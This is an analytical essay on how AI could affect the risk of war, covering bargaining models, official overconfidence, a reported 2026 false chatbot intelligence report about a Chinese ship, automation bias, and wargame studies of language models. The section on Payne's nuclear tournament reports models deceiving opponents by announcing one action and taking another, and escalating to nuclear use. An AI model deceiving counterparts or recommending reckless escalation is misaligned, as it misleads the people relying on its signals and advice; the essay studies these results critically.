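Slantchev and Tarar reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that no government can impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. In their model, as in the earlier example of a resolute or reluctant rival, one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but here that side is unsure of the other's strength. Suppose B's chance of winning is either 0.8 or 0.3, A considers the two equally likely, and war costs each side 0.1. Offering B 0.7 guarantees peace and leaves A with 0.3. Offering 0.2, which only a weak B accepts, gives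 A 0.45 on average, so A offers 0.2 and war follows half the time.

B's refusal tells A that B is strong, as Fey and Ramsay say it should, but in this model the war has already begun by then. If A had time to make a second offer, it would have good reason to offer more. Ignorance is therefore more dangerous when decisions are fast. *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (2020) calls the dispute "hotly contested".

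All of this applies to leaders who draw the right conclusion from a rival's actions. As Slantchev and Tarar acknowledge, a leader who thinks the enemy does not know how weak it is will learn nothing from the enemy's willingness to fight. How often leaders think this way is a question for psychology.

### How overconfident officials are

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman collected the largest public body of evidence on the judgement of national security officials. Four military colleges in North America and Europe gave his survey to their students, who were mostly officers on the way to senior rank, with some diplomats, intelligence analysts and other civilians. The students came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and over 90 per cent of most year groups took part. Each participant read 30 to 40 statements, such as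 that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. The 1,894 officials made 63,130 judgements.

Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

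Friedman scored each official by the average squared distance between their estimates and the truth, so lower scores are better. Someone who answered "50 per cent" to every question would score 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 per cent of them did worse than 0.250. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were more often true, but they lost the benefit of it through overconfidence. Ninety-six per cent would have scored better by moving every answer closer to 50 per cent.

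Another part of the survey comes close to measuring mutual optimism. In one question, Friedman asked half the officials for the chances that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and the other half for the chances of the reverse. The two averages should add up to no more than 100 per cent. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110 per cent. If two governments' estimates of their chances in war showed the same bias, a + b would be 1.1. If war cost each side 0.1, the bargaining range would shrink by half. Overconfidence would rule out a deal only if the total cost of war were below 0.1 or the two leaders were much more biased than average.

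The bias also affects how officials see threats. In 2002 American analysts decided that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, when it wanted them for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that analysts make this kind of mistake more easily when they test one hypothesis without comparing it with others.

A quick survey measures intuition, which government staff and procedures may correct. According to Friedman, an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were not confident enough. He replies that leaders in a crisis often have no time for careful analysis, and that first impressions influence later thinking even when there is time. He also gave some officials, chosen at random, a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, a real improvement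 for so little effort. But the officials who heard the explanation would still have scored better by answering "50 per cent" every time.

In *Overconfidence in wargames*, Dominic Johnson and colleagues (2006) tested whether overconfident people are more likely to start wars. About 200 volunteers predicted how well they would do compared with the other players, then played the leaders of fictional countries in a dispute over diamonds. On average they expected to do better than they did, and the most overconfident were the most likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

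The volunteers risked little and answered to nobody, so the game can't be used to estimate how often real leaders attack. The experimenters also didn't make anyone overconfident, so some other trait, such as a taste for competition, could explain both the high expectations and the attacks. Still, it would be a mistake to dismiss the result just because the players were not officials. Friedman gave one of his surveys to 775 members of the public, and they were about as overconfident as the officers.

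### Theories of quick victory

Michael O'Hanlon, in his Brookings commentary on AI and the risk of war, argues that aggressors often attack because they expect a quick and fairly easy victory, and that they often base this expectation on new technology. In 1914, Germany trusted its railways and industry to beat France quickly. After defeating France in 1940, Hitler sent an army without winter coats into the Soviet Union. The airpower theorists Giulio Douhet and Billy Mitchell expected bombing to terrorise populations into surrender, but neither Britain nor Germany gave in. In Korea, first the North Koreans and then the Americans were overconfident. The United States expected helicopters and bombers to defeat the Viet Cong, and in 2003 it expected precision weapons to make the Iraq war easy. Vladimir Putin may have expected the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 to go almost as smoothly as his seizure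 of Crimea in 2014.

O'Hanlon fears that AI could inspire the next such theory, because it speeds up combat and could help attack an enemy's command systems. A government might come to believe it could remove a rival's leaders before they could respond.

His list contains mostly failures, though he concedes that rapid victories sometimes happen. A fair test would also count leaders who had a theory of quick victory and were right, as Hitler was about France, and leaders who had such a theory but did not attack. Some of his cases are also debatable. Years before 1914, Moltke, the German chief of staff, warned the Kaiser that the next war would be long and exhausting, so not all German leaders believed in a quick victory. The list is better evidence that leaders misjudge how long wars will last than that new technology makes them start wars.

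Successes may be more dangerous than failures because they make the next theory more believable. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) traces how the apparently decisive role of precision strikes in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged Western forces to rely on them. Precision weapons made up 8 per cent of the munitions that American forces fired in that war and 68 per cent in Iraq in 2003. Yet the strikes meant to kill senior Iraqi leaders that year missed them and killed more than 100 bystanders. In Afghanistan, years of industrial-scale targeting did not stop the Taliban from retaking the country.

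### Why AI makes strength harder to judge

Analysts can count tanks in satellite photographs, and they can also see data centres, the buildings that house the computers on which AI runs. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on rivalry between AI powers, points out that it is far harder to tell from outside which algorithms those computers are running and what those algorithms can do. The essay predicts that this will get harder as developers keep their best models for internal use, though spies inside a rival's leading project could still learn a good deal.

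A government that wanted to prove its strength would also struggle to do so. A nuclear test showed the world that a bomb worked and did not weaken the rest of the arsenal. But a trick that fools a rival's drones, or a secret flaw in the rival's networks, loses its value once the rival has seen it. The government could show a swarm of drones hitting targets on a test range, but foreign observers would not know whether the swarm would still work under jamming or whether the organisers had staged the display.

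A government may not know how well its own untested software will work, so it could not reveal its true strength even if it were completely honest. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* attributes this problem to the fact that commercial AI systems learn from plentiful data and constant practice, while war is rare and confusing, and the enemy tries to make the data misleading.

The same article revives the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. Parnas pointed out that military software usually becomes reliable only after repairs in the field. Programmers flew to navy ships by helicopter to fix faults, and soldiers in Vietnam wrote debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A missile defence system would have to work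 the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, against targets the enemy could alter on the day of the attack.

Modern AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote, and armies have used some of them in Ukraine and Gaza. Those wars provide evidence about drones and targeting tools, but much less about how the same tools would perform against a great power that had prepared to deceive them, or about a disarming cyberattack, which nobody has tried.

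Better data can even increase overconfidence if they cover only part of what decides a war. Sensors record where an enemy's vehicles are and how many of them a strike has destroyed. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde argue that the targeting systems that use these data register that the enemy fights but have no way to record why. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan sent out Human Terrain Teams to study local society, but commanders largely set their findings aside and relied on remote surveillance and targeting.

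A can misjudge its own chances if it overlooks will and politics. Suppose a model predicts that A would destroy B's main forces in 80 per cent of wars, and A's leaders take this as their chance of winning. If in half of those cases B would fight on as a guerrilla force and eventually wear A down, A's true chance is only 40 per cent. The mistake is harder to notice because the model may be accurate about the battle.

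### Signals sent through machines

Governments also learn about each other from how they behave in a crisis. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* recalls that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy needed to know how far the Soviet Union was willing to go more than he needed to know how many missiles it had in Cuba. He had to infer this from Soviet behaviour, and he could do so only if that behaviour reflected a decision.

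A warship might turn back just before it reaches a blockade. If its captain turned on orders from the capital, the blockading side learns that its rival wants to avoid a fight. If navigation software turned the ship because of a faulty sensor reading, the blockading side learns nothing about its rival's intentions, but it may still think that its threat worked and demand more. Software that steers a ship across the blockade line could instead make the blockading side wrongly think that its rival is willing to fight. In RAND's wargame, the American players could not interpret the lone destroyer that China sent on its AI's instructions.

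Unmanned forces also make it harder to show resolve. During the Cold War, the American garrison in West Berlin was too small to stop a Soviet attack, but an attack would have killed American soldiers, so Washington was expected to respond. A garrison of drones would be a less credible commitment, because losing it would kill no soldiers and put less pressure on a president to respond.

Machines might make some threats clearer. A government could announce that its defences will fire automatically on any aircraft that enters a certain zone. A rival that believes this can't hope that the defenders will lose their nerve. But the rival must also believe that the software works as described and that nobody will switch it off, and neither is easy to prove. The government would also lose the chance to show restraint when an airliner or a lost pilot strays into the zone.

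Just Security cites research suggesting that a government that blames a fatal mistake on its software to calm a crisis could make it worse. National security experts seemed more inclined to escalate after an AI system made an error, such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft, than after a human made the same error. They may want to punish a rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions. The finding is tentative, and the experts were answering questions about an imaginary crisis, without the danger of a real one.

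### Whether uncertainty can keep the peace

If nobody knows what AI weapons can do, leaders may decide that war is too risky. Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, developed a measure of how unpredictable the result of a war would be and compared it with the record of conflict between states. They found that greater uncertainty was associated with less conflict, which they attribute to prudence.

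The basic bargaining model can't show this, because it assumes leaders care only about average outcomes. Suppose A's leader values an even chance of winning the whole prize the same as a sure 0.4 of it. Fighting costs 0.1, so this leader would settle for 0.3 instead of the 0.4 that a leader who cared only about averages would need. If B's leader is just as cautious, the bargaining range doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Under these assumptions, a technology that made the outcome of war harder to predict could make war less likely.

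*Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) studies a government that must decide how much to share with an opposing group whose military power it does not know. The government offers enough to guarantee peace when its uncertainty is low, but is willing to risk war when its uncertainty is high. The same is true in the example based on Slantchev and Tarar's model, where A made the low offer because B's chance of winning could be 0.8 or 0.3. If that chance could only be 0.6 or 0.5, A would choose peace, because it would keep 0.5 for certain with the generous offer and an average of 0.45 with the low one. B's average strength is the same in both cases, but when the range is wider, the generous offer gives away much more to an opponent who may turn out to be weak.

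These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. Bas and Schub studied luck in battle, which neither side can predict and which gives both a reason for caution. In Taylor's model, the government lacks a fact about its opponent, which can tempt it to gamble. AI could increase both kinds of uncertainty, because untested software makes the outcome of a battle harder for anyone to predict and secret software hides one side's strength from the other.

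Even the first kind deters only leaders who recognise it. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty about an opponent promotes peace when the evidence justifies it, but can make war more likely when leaders overstate how precise their information is. He expects this error most often when the officials who run a state's diplomacy don't help make the estimates and when leaders have no combat experience.

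Suppose a government would gain 1 from a disarming cyberattack that succeeded and lose 2 from one that failed. On average, attacking is better than doing nothing only if the chance of success is above two thirds. Advisers who put that chance at 90 per cent would recommend the attack. If they were as overconfident as Friedman's officials, the true chance would be 57 per cent, and the attack would on average leave the government worse off.

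## What happens when leaders rely on AI advice

Bad advice can also reach commanders who do not know that software produced it. In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, American forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the military had started to act on the report. They traced the claim about the cargo to a chatbot's mistake.

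### A false report about a Chinese ship

The error began with information from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Hindustan Times, citing CNN, an analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and reached the wrong conclusion about what was on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

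Commanders treated the analyst's report like any other and began to prepare an interception. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials took a closer look. They found that the analyst had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, so they stopped the operation.

This account comes entirely from people CNN did not name. Four of them described the preparations. Hindustan Times attributes the detail about the boarding party to two of them, while Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes it to all four. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii answered CNN's request for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

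One source said that the report "almost started a war", but an older case gives some reason to doubt that. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none. Beijing was furious, but neither side fired a shot. The 2026 operation was more dangerous, because the US military was preparing to board by force during a war and China's navy is far stronger than it was in 1993. Even so, war with China would have required further mistakes, such as a fight on deck or a Chinese decision to retaliate.

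The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without AI, but in 2026 AI made it easier. An analyst who reads the intercepts and the public records separately has to notice which of them supports the conclusion, while a chatbot that merges them can make one guess look like agreement between two sources. The second use of AI then put the guess into a format that officers had learned to trust.

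Officials caught the error, but only after aircraft had taken off, and none of the published accounts explains what prompted them to look again. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when selecting targets. Without a count of those errors, outsiders cannot tell whether officials usually catch them or were lucky this time.

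An AI tool can lower the error rate and still increase the number of errors that reach commanders, if the agency using it then produces more reports than its reviewers can check. Suppose an agency writes 2,000 reports a year, of which 2 per cent contain a serious mistake. Reviewers examine every report and catch nine mistakes in ten, so 4 of the 40 mistakes get through. With AI, the agency writes 10,000 reports and the error rate falls to 1 per cent, but the reviewers still have time for only 2,000. They now see about 20 of the 100 mistakes and catch 18, so about 82 reach commanders, roughly twenty times as many as before.

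Agencies seem to be moving in this direction. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that some older intelligence officials told CNN that AI had put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. In April 2026 the CIA announced its first intelligence report written without human involvement. The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

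### Two routes into the decision to fight

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish two ways existing AI could enter a state's decision to go to war. One is automated self-defence, in which a machine's own response may start the war, and the other is decision support, in which people still make the choice.

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks imagines autonomous underwater vehicles from two states meeting at sea, where one fires a warning shot. A human captain would understand that the other side had deliberately missed, but a vehicle whose designers never provided for such signals may detect only that something has fired at it. This could happen without either government deciding to fight or either machine malfunctioning in the ordinary sense.

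Several governments have promised to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise rules out automated launches, but it still allows leaders to use AI to help them decide, so a president who ordered a launch because of a false AI assessment would not be breaking it.

AI influenced the decision in the ship incident even less directly. An analyst asked a machine what was in the vessel's hold, and commanders decided for themselves whether to board. Erskine and Miller accept that AI already contributes indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. They call its more direct use in decisions on war "imminent and inevitable", because governments and companies already rely on such systems elsewhere, states want to match their rivals, and technology companies profit from military sales. These are good reasons to expect it, though not to call it inevitable.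 Erskine and Miller acknowledge that their proposal is still speculative.

### Why a person who decides may only endorse

Erskine and Miller doubt that the option to reject an AI recommendation is much of a safeguard, because leaders may be unable to understand or audit the calculation behind it, may have little time, and may share the general human tendency to defer to computers. They fear that leaders could end up only endorsing what the software produces.

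Chatbots add to the problem because they write like people. Erskine and Miller argue that users credit them with reflection and a concern for truth, when the systems only predict which symbol is likely to come next. Their claim that such systems "always make things up" and are sometimes right by coincidence goes too far, since a system that answers most questions in a field correctly is not doing so by chance. But their practical warning holds without that claim, because a chatbot can write a false statement about a cargo as fluently as a true one, so the prose gives the reader no reason to check.

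Bad advice can change a leader's decision even if the leader only partly defers to it. In the example based on Schelling's model, a government preferred to wait as long as it put the chance of an enemy attack below 50 per cent. Suppose a president puts the chance at 40 per cent and the software wrongly puts it at 70. If the president gives the software's figure a quarter of the weight, the combined estimate is 47.5 per cent and the government waits. If the president gives it half the weight, the estimate is 55 per cent and the government attacks, even though the president's own judgement counted equally.

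The American intelligence community has 18 organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect many of them to build their own AI tools, so a president in a crisis could receive conflicting assessments. They treat this mainly as a source of confusion, but disagreement could also be useful because it would show the president that at least one system was wrong. The greater danger may be agreement among systems that share the same flaws. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones with superficial changes, according to Știrile ProTV. Agreement between copies of the same model is weak evidence that they are right, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

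Some researchers expect better results when people work with AI. Erskine and Miller describe work by Karina Vold, who argues that decision-support systems could help commanders narrow and rank their options, visualise a situation and cope with fatigue. A tired officer may well decide better with a good tool than without one. The gain depends on whether the officer can recognise when the tool is wrong, and psychologists have tested how well people do this.

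### Experiments on automation bias

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor the gauges of a simple flight simulator. Half of them had a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes failed to report a problem that the gauges showed. Students without the aid noticed 97 per cent of those problems, and students with it noticed 59 per cent. At other times the aid gave students an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, and they followed it about two thirds of the time.

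In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how people use AI advice in a task closer to war. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, gave them advice from either a person or an AI system, and then let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on how hard the task was, how confident people were in themselves, and how the researchers described the system.

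If the same holds for officials, a short introduction to AI could make them worse at judging its advice by moving them from distrust to too much trust. CNN's sources similarly said that young analysts are used to the tools and question them less. But Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public on a task with no consequences. An intelligence officer's training, colleagues and fear of losing their career might encourage checking, while pressure from superiors to report quickly might discourage it.

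Military crews have made fatal errors both by trusting computers too much and by trusting them too little. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had seconds to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. In 1988, the computers of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* correctly recorded that an Iranian airliner was climbing. Members of the crew, who were in a gunfight with Iranian boats and expected an air attack, reported that it was descending towards them. The captain shot it down, killing 290 people. He would probably not have fired if the crew had relied on the computers' data.

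So people have to know when to trust AI, not just trust it less. That is difficult when they cannot see how it reached its answer, and harder when nobody tells them that they are reading its work. Automation bias may explain why the analyst in 2026 accepted the chatbot's conclusion, but it does not explain the commanders' mistake, because they thought they had an ordinary report. The analyst already knew that AI had drawn the conclusion, but a label saying so could have helped the commanders.

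### The first crises played by language models

The chatbot in the ship case got a fact wrong, but an adviser can also give reckless advice based on correct facts. To find out whether AI systems tend to do this, researchers have had language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, play the leaders of states in invented crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, published by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, describes an influential early simulation. In each 14-day game, the same model controlled eight fictional nations, which chose each day from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three starting situations (a calm one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. All five models escalated to some degree, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict,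 and some runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to behave as a helpful assistant.

That game had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate similar teams. People and models often agreed on the broad response but differed on particular actions. According to the summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Changing the character of the simulated players also made little difference to their actions, even when a model was told that they were strict pacifists.

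These experiments used models that developers replaced long ago, so they are now mostly of historical interest. Lamparth's comparison with experts is still unusual, and later studies would be more informative if they had included one.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used more recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the instructions described the other's leader as tolerant of risk.

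In every turn, each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned each a number, from −95 to 1,000, but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act, and told only the model whose choice had been replaced. This happened in 86 per cent of the games.

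The models deceived their opponents by announcing one action and taking another. At low levels of violence, Claude 84 per cent of the time did what it had announced. Once it reached the middle of the scale, 70 per cent of the time it went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust although the pattern was in their record of the game. Gemini did what it had announced only about half the time at any level. This matters to any government that uses such a model to draft its signals to a rival.

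The AI models also never chose a concession in about 650 decisions, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. The most conciliatory action they took was a return to the starting position, which they chose 45 times. In the bargaining model, by contrast, conceding something to a stronger rival is often the sensible choice.

The rules may explain some of this. Every game produced a winner, usually by knockout and otherwise on the final balance between the two sides. A player who conceded territory moved closer to losing, and there seems to have been no outcome in which both sides did better by keeping the peace than by fighting. If so, the game left out what makes concessions reasonable, and we can infer little from the models' refusal about what they would advise a government that could live with a compromise.

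### What the 95 per cent means

People who cite the tournament usually quote the figure of 95 per cent, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. Payne uses it for two results. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, in 95 per cent of games. The same percentage of games involved what Payne classes as tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller nuclear weapons on military targets. There were 21 games, so each figure represents 20 games.

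The unit is the game, and one side was enough for a game to count as having nuclear use. The results for each model are lower:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are consistent with a count in which each model appeared 14 times, twelve against rivals and twice in the game against itself. On that count, the models crossed the tactical threshold in 32 of 42 appearances, or 76 per cent. These figures do not measure how likely a model is to recommend a nuclear strike when somebody asks it for advice. Each side had an average of 16 turns per game, and an appearance counted if the model crossed the threshold in any of them.

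Even "use" may be too strong a word for some cases. Payne's category covers every action numbered 450 or above, including the threat of all-out nuclear attack, which is number 850. When Claude made that threat in one game, its stated reasoning was that the threat stayed "below actual nuclear use". A side that went straight from conventional fighting to such a threat would apparently have been counted as using nuclear weapons even if it had fired none.

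All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In one case, Gemini chose it deliberately, by the fourth turn of a scenario about the fear of a first strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose something less (a final nuclear warning in one, an expanded nuclear campaign in the other), and the accident rule turned its choice into all-out war.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred the models. After 268 actions at the nuclear level, opponents reduced their own violence 25 per cent of the time, and only 18 per cent once the action passed the tactical threshold. The conclusion would be firmer if Payne had compared these rates with how often opponents backed down after a conventional attack. If opponents backed down after only 10 per cent of conventional attacks, nuclear threats would look fairly effective.

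### Deadlines and the restrained adviser

The result most relevant to choosing an adviser is that GPT-5.2 escalated more often when the scenario set a deadline. Nine of the games had no explicit deadline and twelve had one. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious to the point of passivity, crossing the tactical nuclear threshold in only 17 per cent of its appearances and losing all four games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six games out of eight.

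In a scenario about regime survival, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns against Gemini. On turn 18 it announced an escalation but took a much milder action. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2's threats exceeded its actions, and predicted a conventional mobilisation for turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose multiple nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and the accident rule expanded them into all-out war.

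Payne suspects that the pattern comes from training models to give answers that human raters prefer. Such training might make a model less likely to escalate unless the alternative is certain defeat. Payne adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. Whatever the cause, officials who tested the model only in open-ended crises would have bought it believing that it was unlikely to escalate.

The evidence for the deadline effect is suggestive but thin. If deadlines had made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against rivals, it would have lost all four open-ended games only about 3 per cent of the time. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, so something else in those scenarios could have caused the change. The mix of opponents also differed: three of the four open-ended games were against Claude, the strongest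 player in open-ended games, while five of the eight games with deadlines were against Gemini, the weakest player overall.

These deadlines also differed from the shortage of time that Petrov faced, because a model with a deadline had as long to reason about each turn as a model without one. The model was losing, and the deadline meant only that the game would soon end. Its escalation therefore looks less like a hasty mistake than like the gamble of a leader who expects to be worse off by waiting.

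Results in other games depended heavily on the model. When Claude played Gemini in Payne's scenario about the credibility of an alliance, the game led to a threat of all-out nuclear attack and was over in 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. These are single games, but they make it hard to claim that language models as a class are hawkish.

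### From a game to a real crisis

Payne compares the tournament with history and finds the rate of nuclear use remarkably high, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A better comparison would be with people playing the same game, because players know that nobody will die. Human players have sometimes escalated to all-out nuclear war, as in Proud Prophet, an American wargame of 1983 in which limited nuclear strikes reportedly grew into a full exchange. But Reid Pauly, who examined the records of Cold War games in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), found that senior American officials and officers were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in play. His findings and the results from the experts in Lamparth's study give some support to the view that the models were more aggressive than such officials, officers and experts would have been, though they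 cannot show by how much.

Games like Payne's can show what a system is capable of doing. After the tournament, a developer could not reasonably claim that its model would never recommend a nuclear strike or deceive an opponent about its intentions. Researchers can also use such games to compare models under identical rules, or one model under different instructions. But they cannot use the games to determine the probability of war in a world where governments use such models, because that would depend on how often crises occur, which questions officials ask, and what officials do with the answers.

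The models in these games also had a different role from the one governments are giving them, because they played the leader and nobody could overrule them. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. An experiment closer to real use would give officials a crisis, let half of them consult a model, and compare the two groups' decisions. The officials might reject a reckless recommendation at once, since a proposal to use nuclear weapons is much easier to recognise as dangerous than a false statement about a cargo. But they might also come to see a conventional strike as moderate because the model had suggested something worse.

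A model's advice also reflects what its users tell it. Payne reports that in every game about a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted against them, and he counts this as support for theories of preventive war. But the rising power's instructions included a warning that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that sentence when explaining its attack. Real governments receive no such instruction and have to judge for themselves whether waiting would hurt them. An official who tells a chatbot that the chance to act in a crisis is running out may get the same reasoning back and mistake it for independent confirmation.

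## How fear of falling behind can lead to war

A government whose rival is growing stronger may accept worse terms later if the rival can compensate it in advance. When no compensation is large enough, the government has a reason to start a preventive war.

### When the rising side cannot offer enough

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period settles both divisions, so the winner gets 2, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A makes the offers. Its chance of winning a war is 0.3 in the first period and 0.8 in the second.

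If B fights now, it has a 0.7 chance of winning, so war is worth 1.4 minus 0.1, or 1.3. If B keeps the peace, it will face a much stronger A in the second period. War would then be worth only 0.1 to B, so A will offer it no more than that. The most A can give B in the first period is the whole prize, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to B, which is less than the 1.3 it expects from war, so B attacks.

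War leaves both sides worse off than they could be. If A gave B the whole of the first prize and 0.4 of the second, B would get 1.4 and A would keep 0.6, compared with only 0.5 from war. But B cannot trust A to hand over more than 0.1 in the second period.

If A's chance of winning rises only to 0.5, war in the second period would be worth 0.4 to B. B can then get up to 1.4 from peace, which is more than the 1.3 it expects from fighting. A has to hand over at least 0.9 of the first prize, but it avoids a war it would probably lose. With these numbers, a deal exists if A's later chance of winning is at most 0.6.

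B attacks here because it expects a peace in which A takes nearly everything, not because it expects A to attack later.

### How likely the shift has to be

In this example both sides know exactly when A will grow stronger, but real governments have to guess whether and when a rival will master a new weapon. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models two states that bargain over a stream of benefits while a new military technology spreads.

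Suppose B already has the weapon and A does not. Let q be B's chance of winning a war while it alone has the weapon, and r its chance once A has it too. In each period A acquires the weapon with probability λ. War costs the two sides cA and cB in every period from then on, and both value the next period's benefits at a fraction δ of this period's. Bas and Coe find that B starts a war if

q − cB + [δ / (1 − δ)] × λ × (q − r − cA − cB) > 1

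Since q − cB is always less than 1, the last bracket must be positive, so the shift in power, q − r, must exceed the total cost of war. Even a very large shift is not enough if it is unlikely to come soon.

If q = 0.9, r = 0.5, war costs each side 0.1, δ = 0.9 and each period is a year, B attacks when it estimates A's chance of getting the weapon at more than about 11 per cent a year. If the weapon would reduce B's chance of winning only to 0.6, that threshold rises to about 22 per cent. At 0.7, the shift is no larger than the combined cost of war, so B does not attack however close A is to getting the weapon. Bas and Coe also find that war is more likely when the shift would last, because a brief disadvantage does the declining side little harm.

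A's chance of success usually grows as its programme advances. This gives B a reason to wait, since it can put off the losses of war until A is close to succeeding. Suppose B would attack once it put the yearly chance above 11 per cent, and the chance is 2 per cent in the first year, 5 in the second, 9 in the third and 14 in the fourth. B waits three years, and A has about a 15 per cent chance of succeeding in that time. If it does, Bas and Coe would say that A "got lucky". A can improve its chances by hiding its progress, because B's reason to attack is strongest when it knows A is about to succeed.

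War can also break out before either side has a new weapon, if both know what the weapon will be and one side expects to lose from it or to face a war over it later. Bas and Coe think such wars should be rare when nobody knows what the next technology will do. Most new technologies change the balance of power only modestly, so leaders without better information have little reason to fight over the next one.

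### Muskets, atomic bombs and the Six-Day War

Bas and Coe apply their model to the Musket Wars, which began among the Māori tribes of New Zealand in the early nineteenth century. European ships visited the northern coast first, so the northern tribes were the first to trade for muskets. Earlier fighting had been local and mostly brief, but the tribes with muskets tried to destroy or enslave those without them. By some estimates, almost 30 years of war reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter. In Bas and Coe's interpretation, the northern tribes attacked because they expected traders to reach their neighbours soon and wanted to use their advantage while it lasted.

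Fear of falling behind plausibly drove Māori tribes to attack, but it is hard to separate from simpler motives. Muskets made attacking easier, and potatoes, which Europeans also brought, fed war parties on long raids. Leaders also had old defeats to avenge. Hongi Hika of Ngāpuhi, for example, fought Ngāti Whātua, who had ambushed his people years before. A tribe that attacked only for revenge, or because it expected an easy victory, would have behaved in much the same way.

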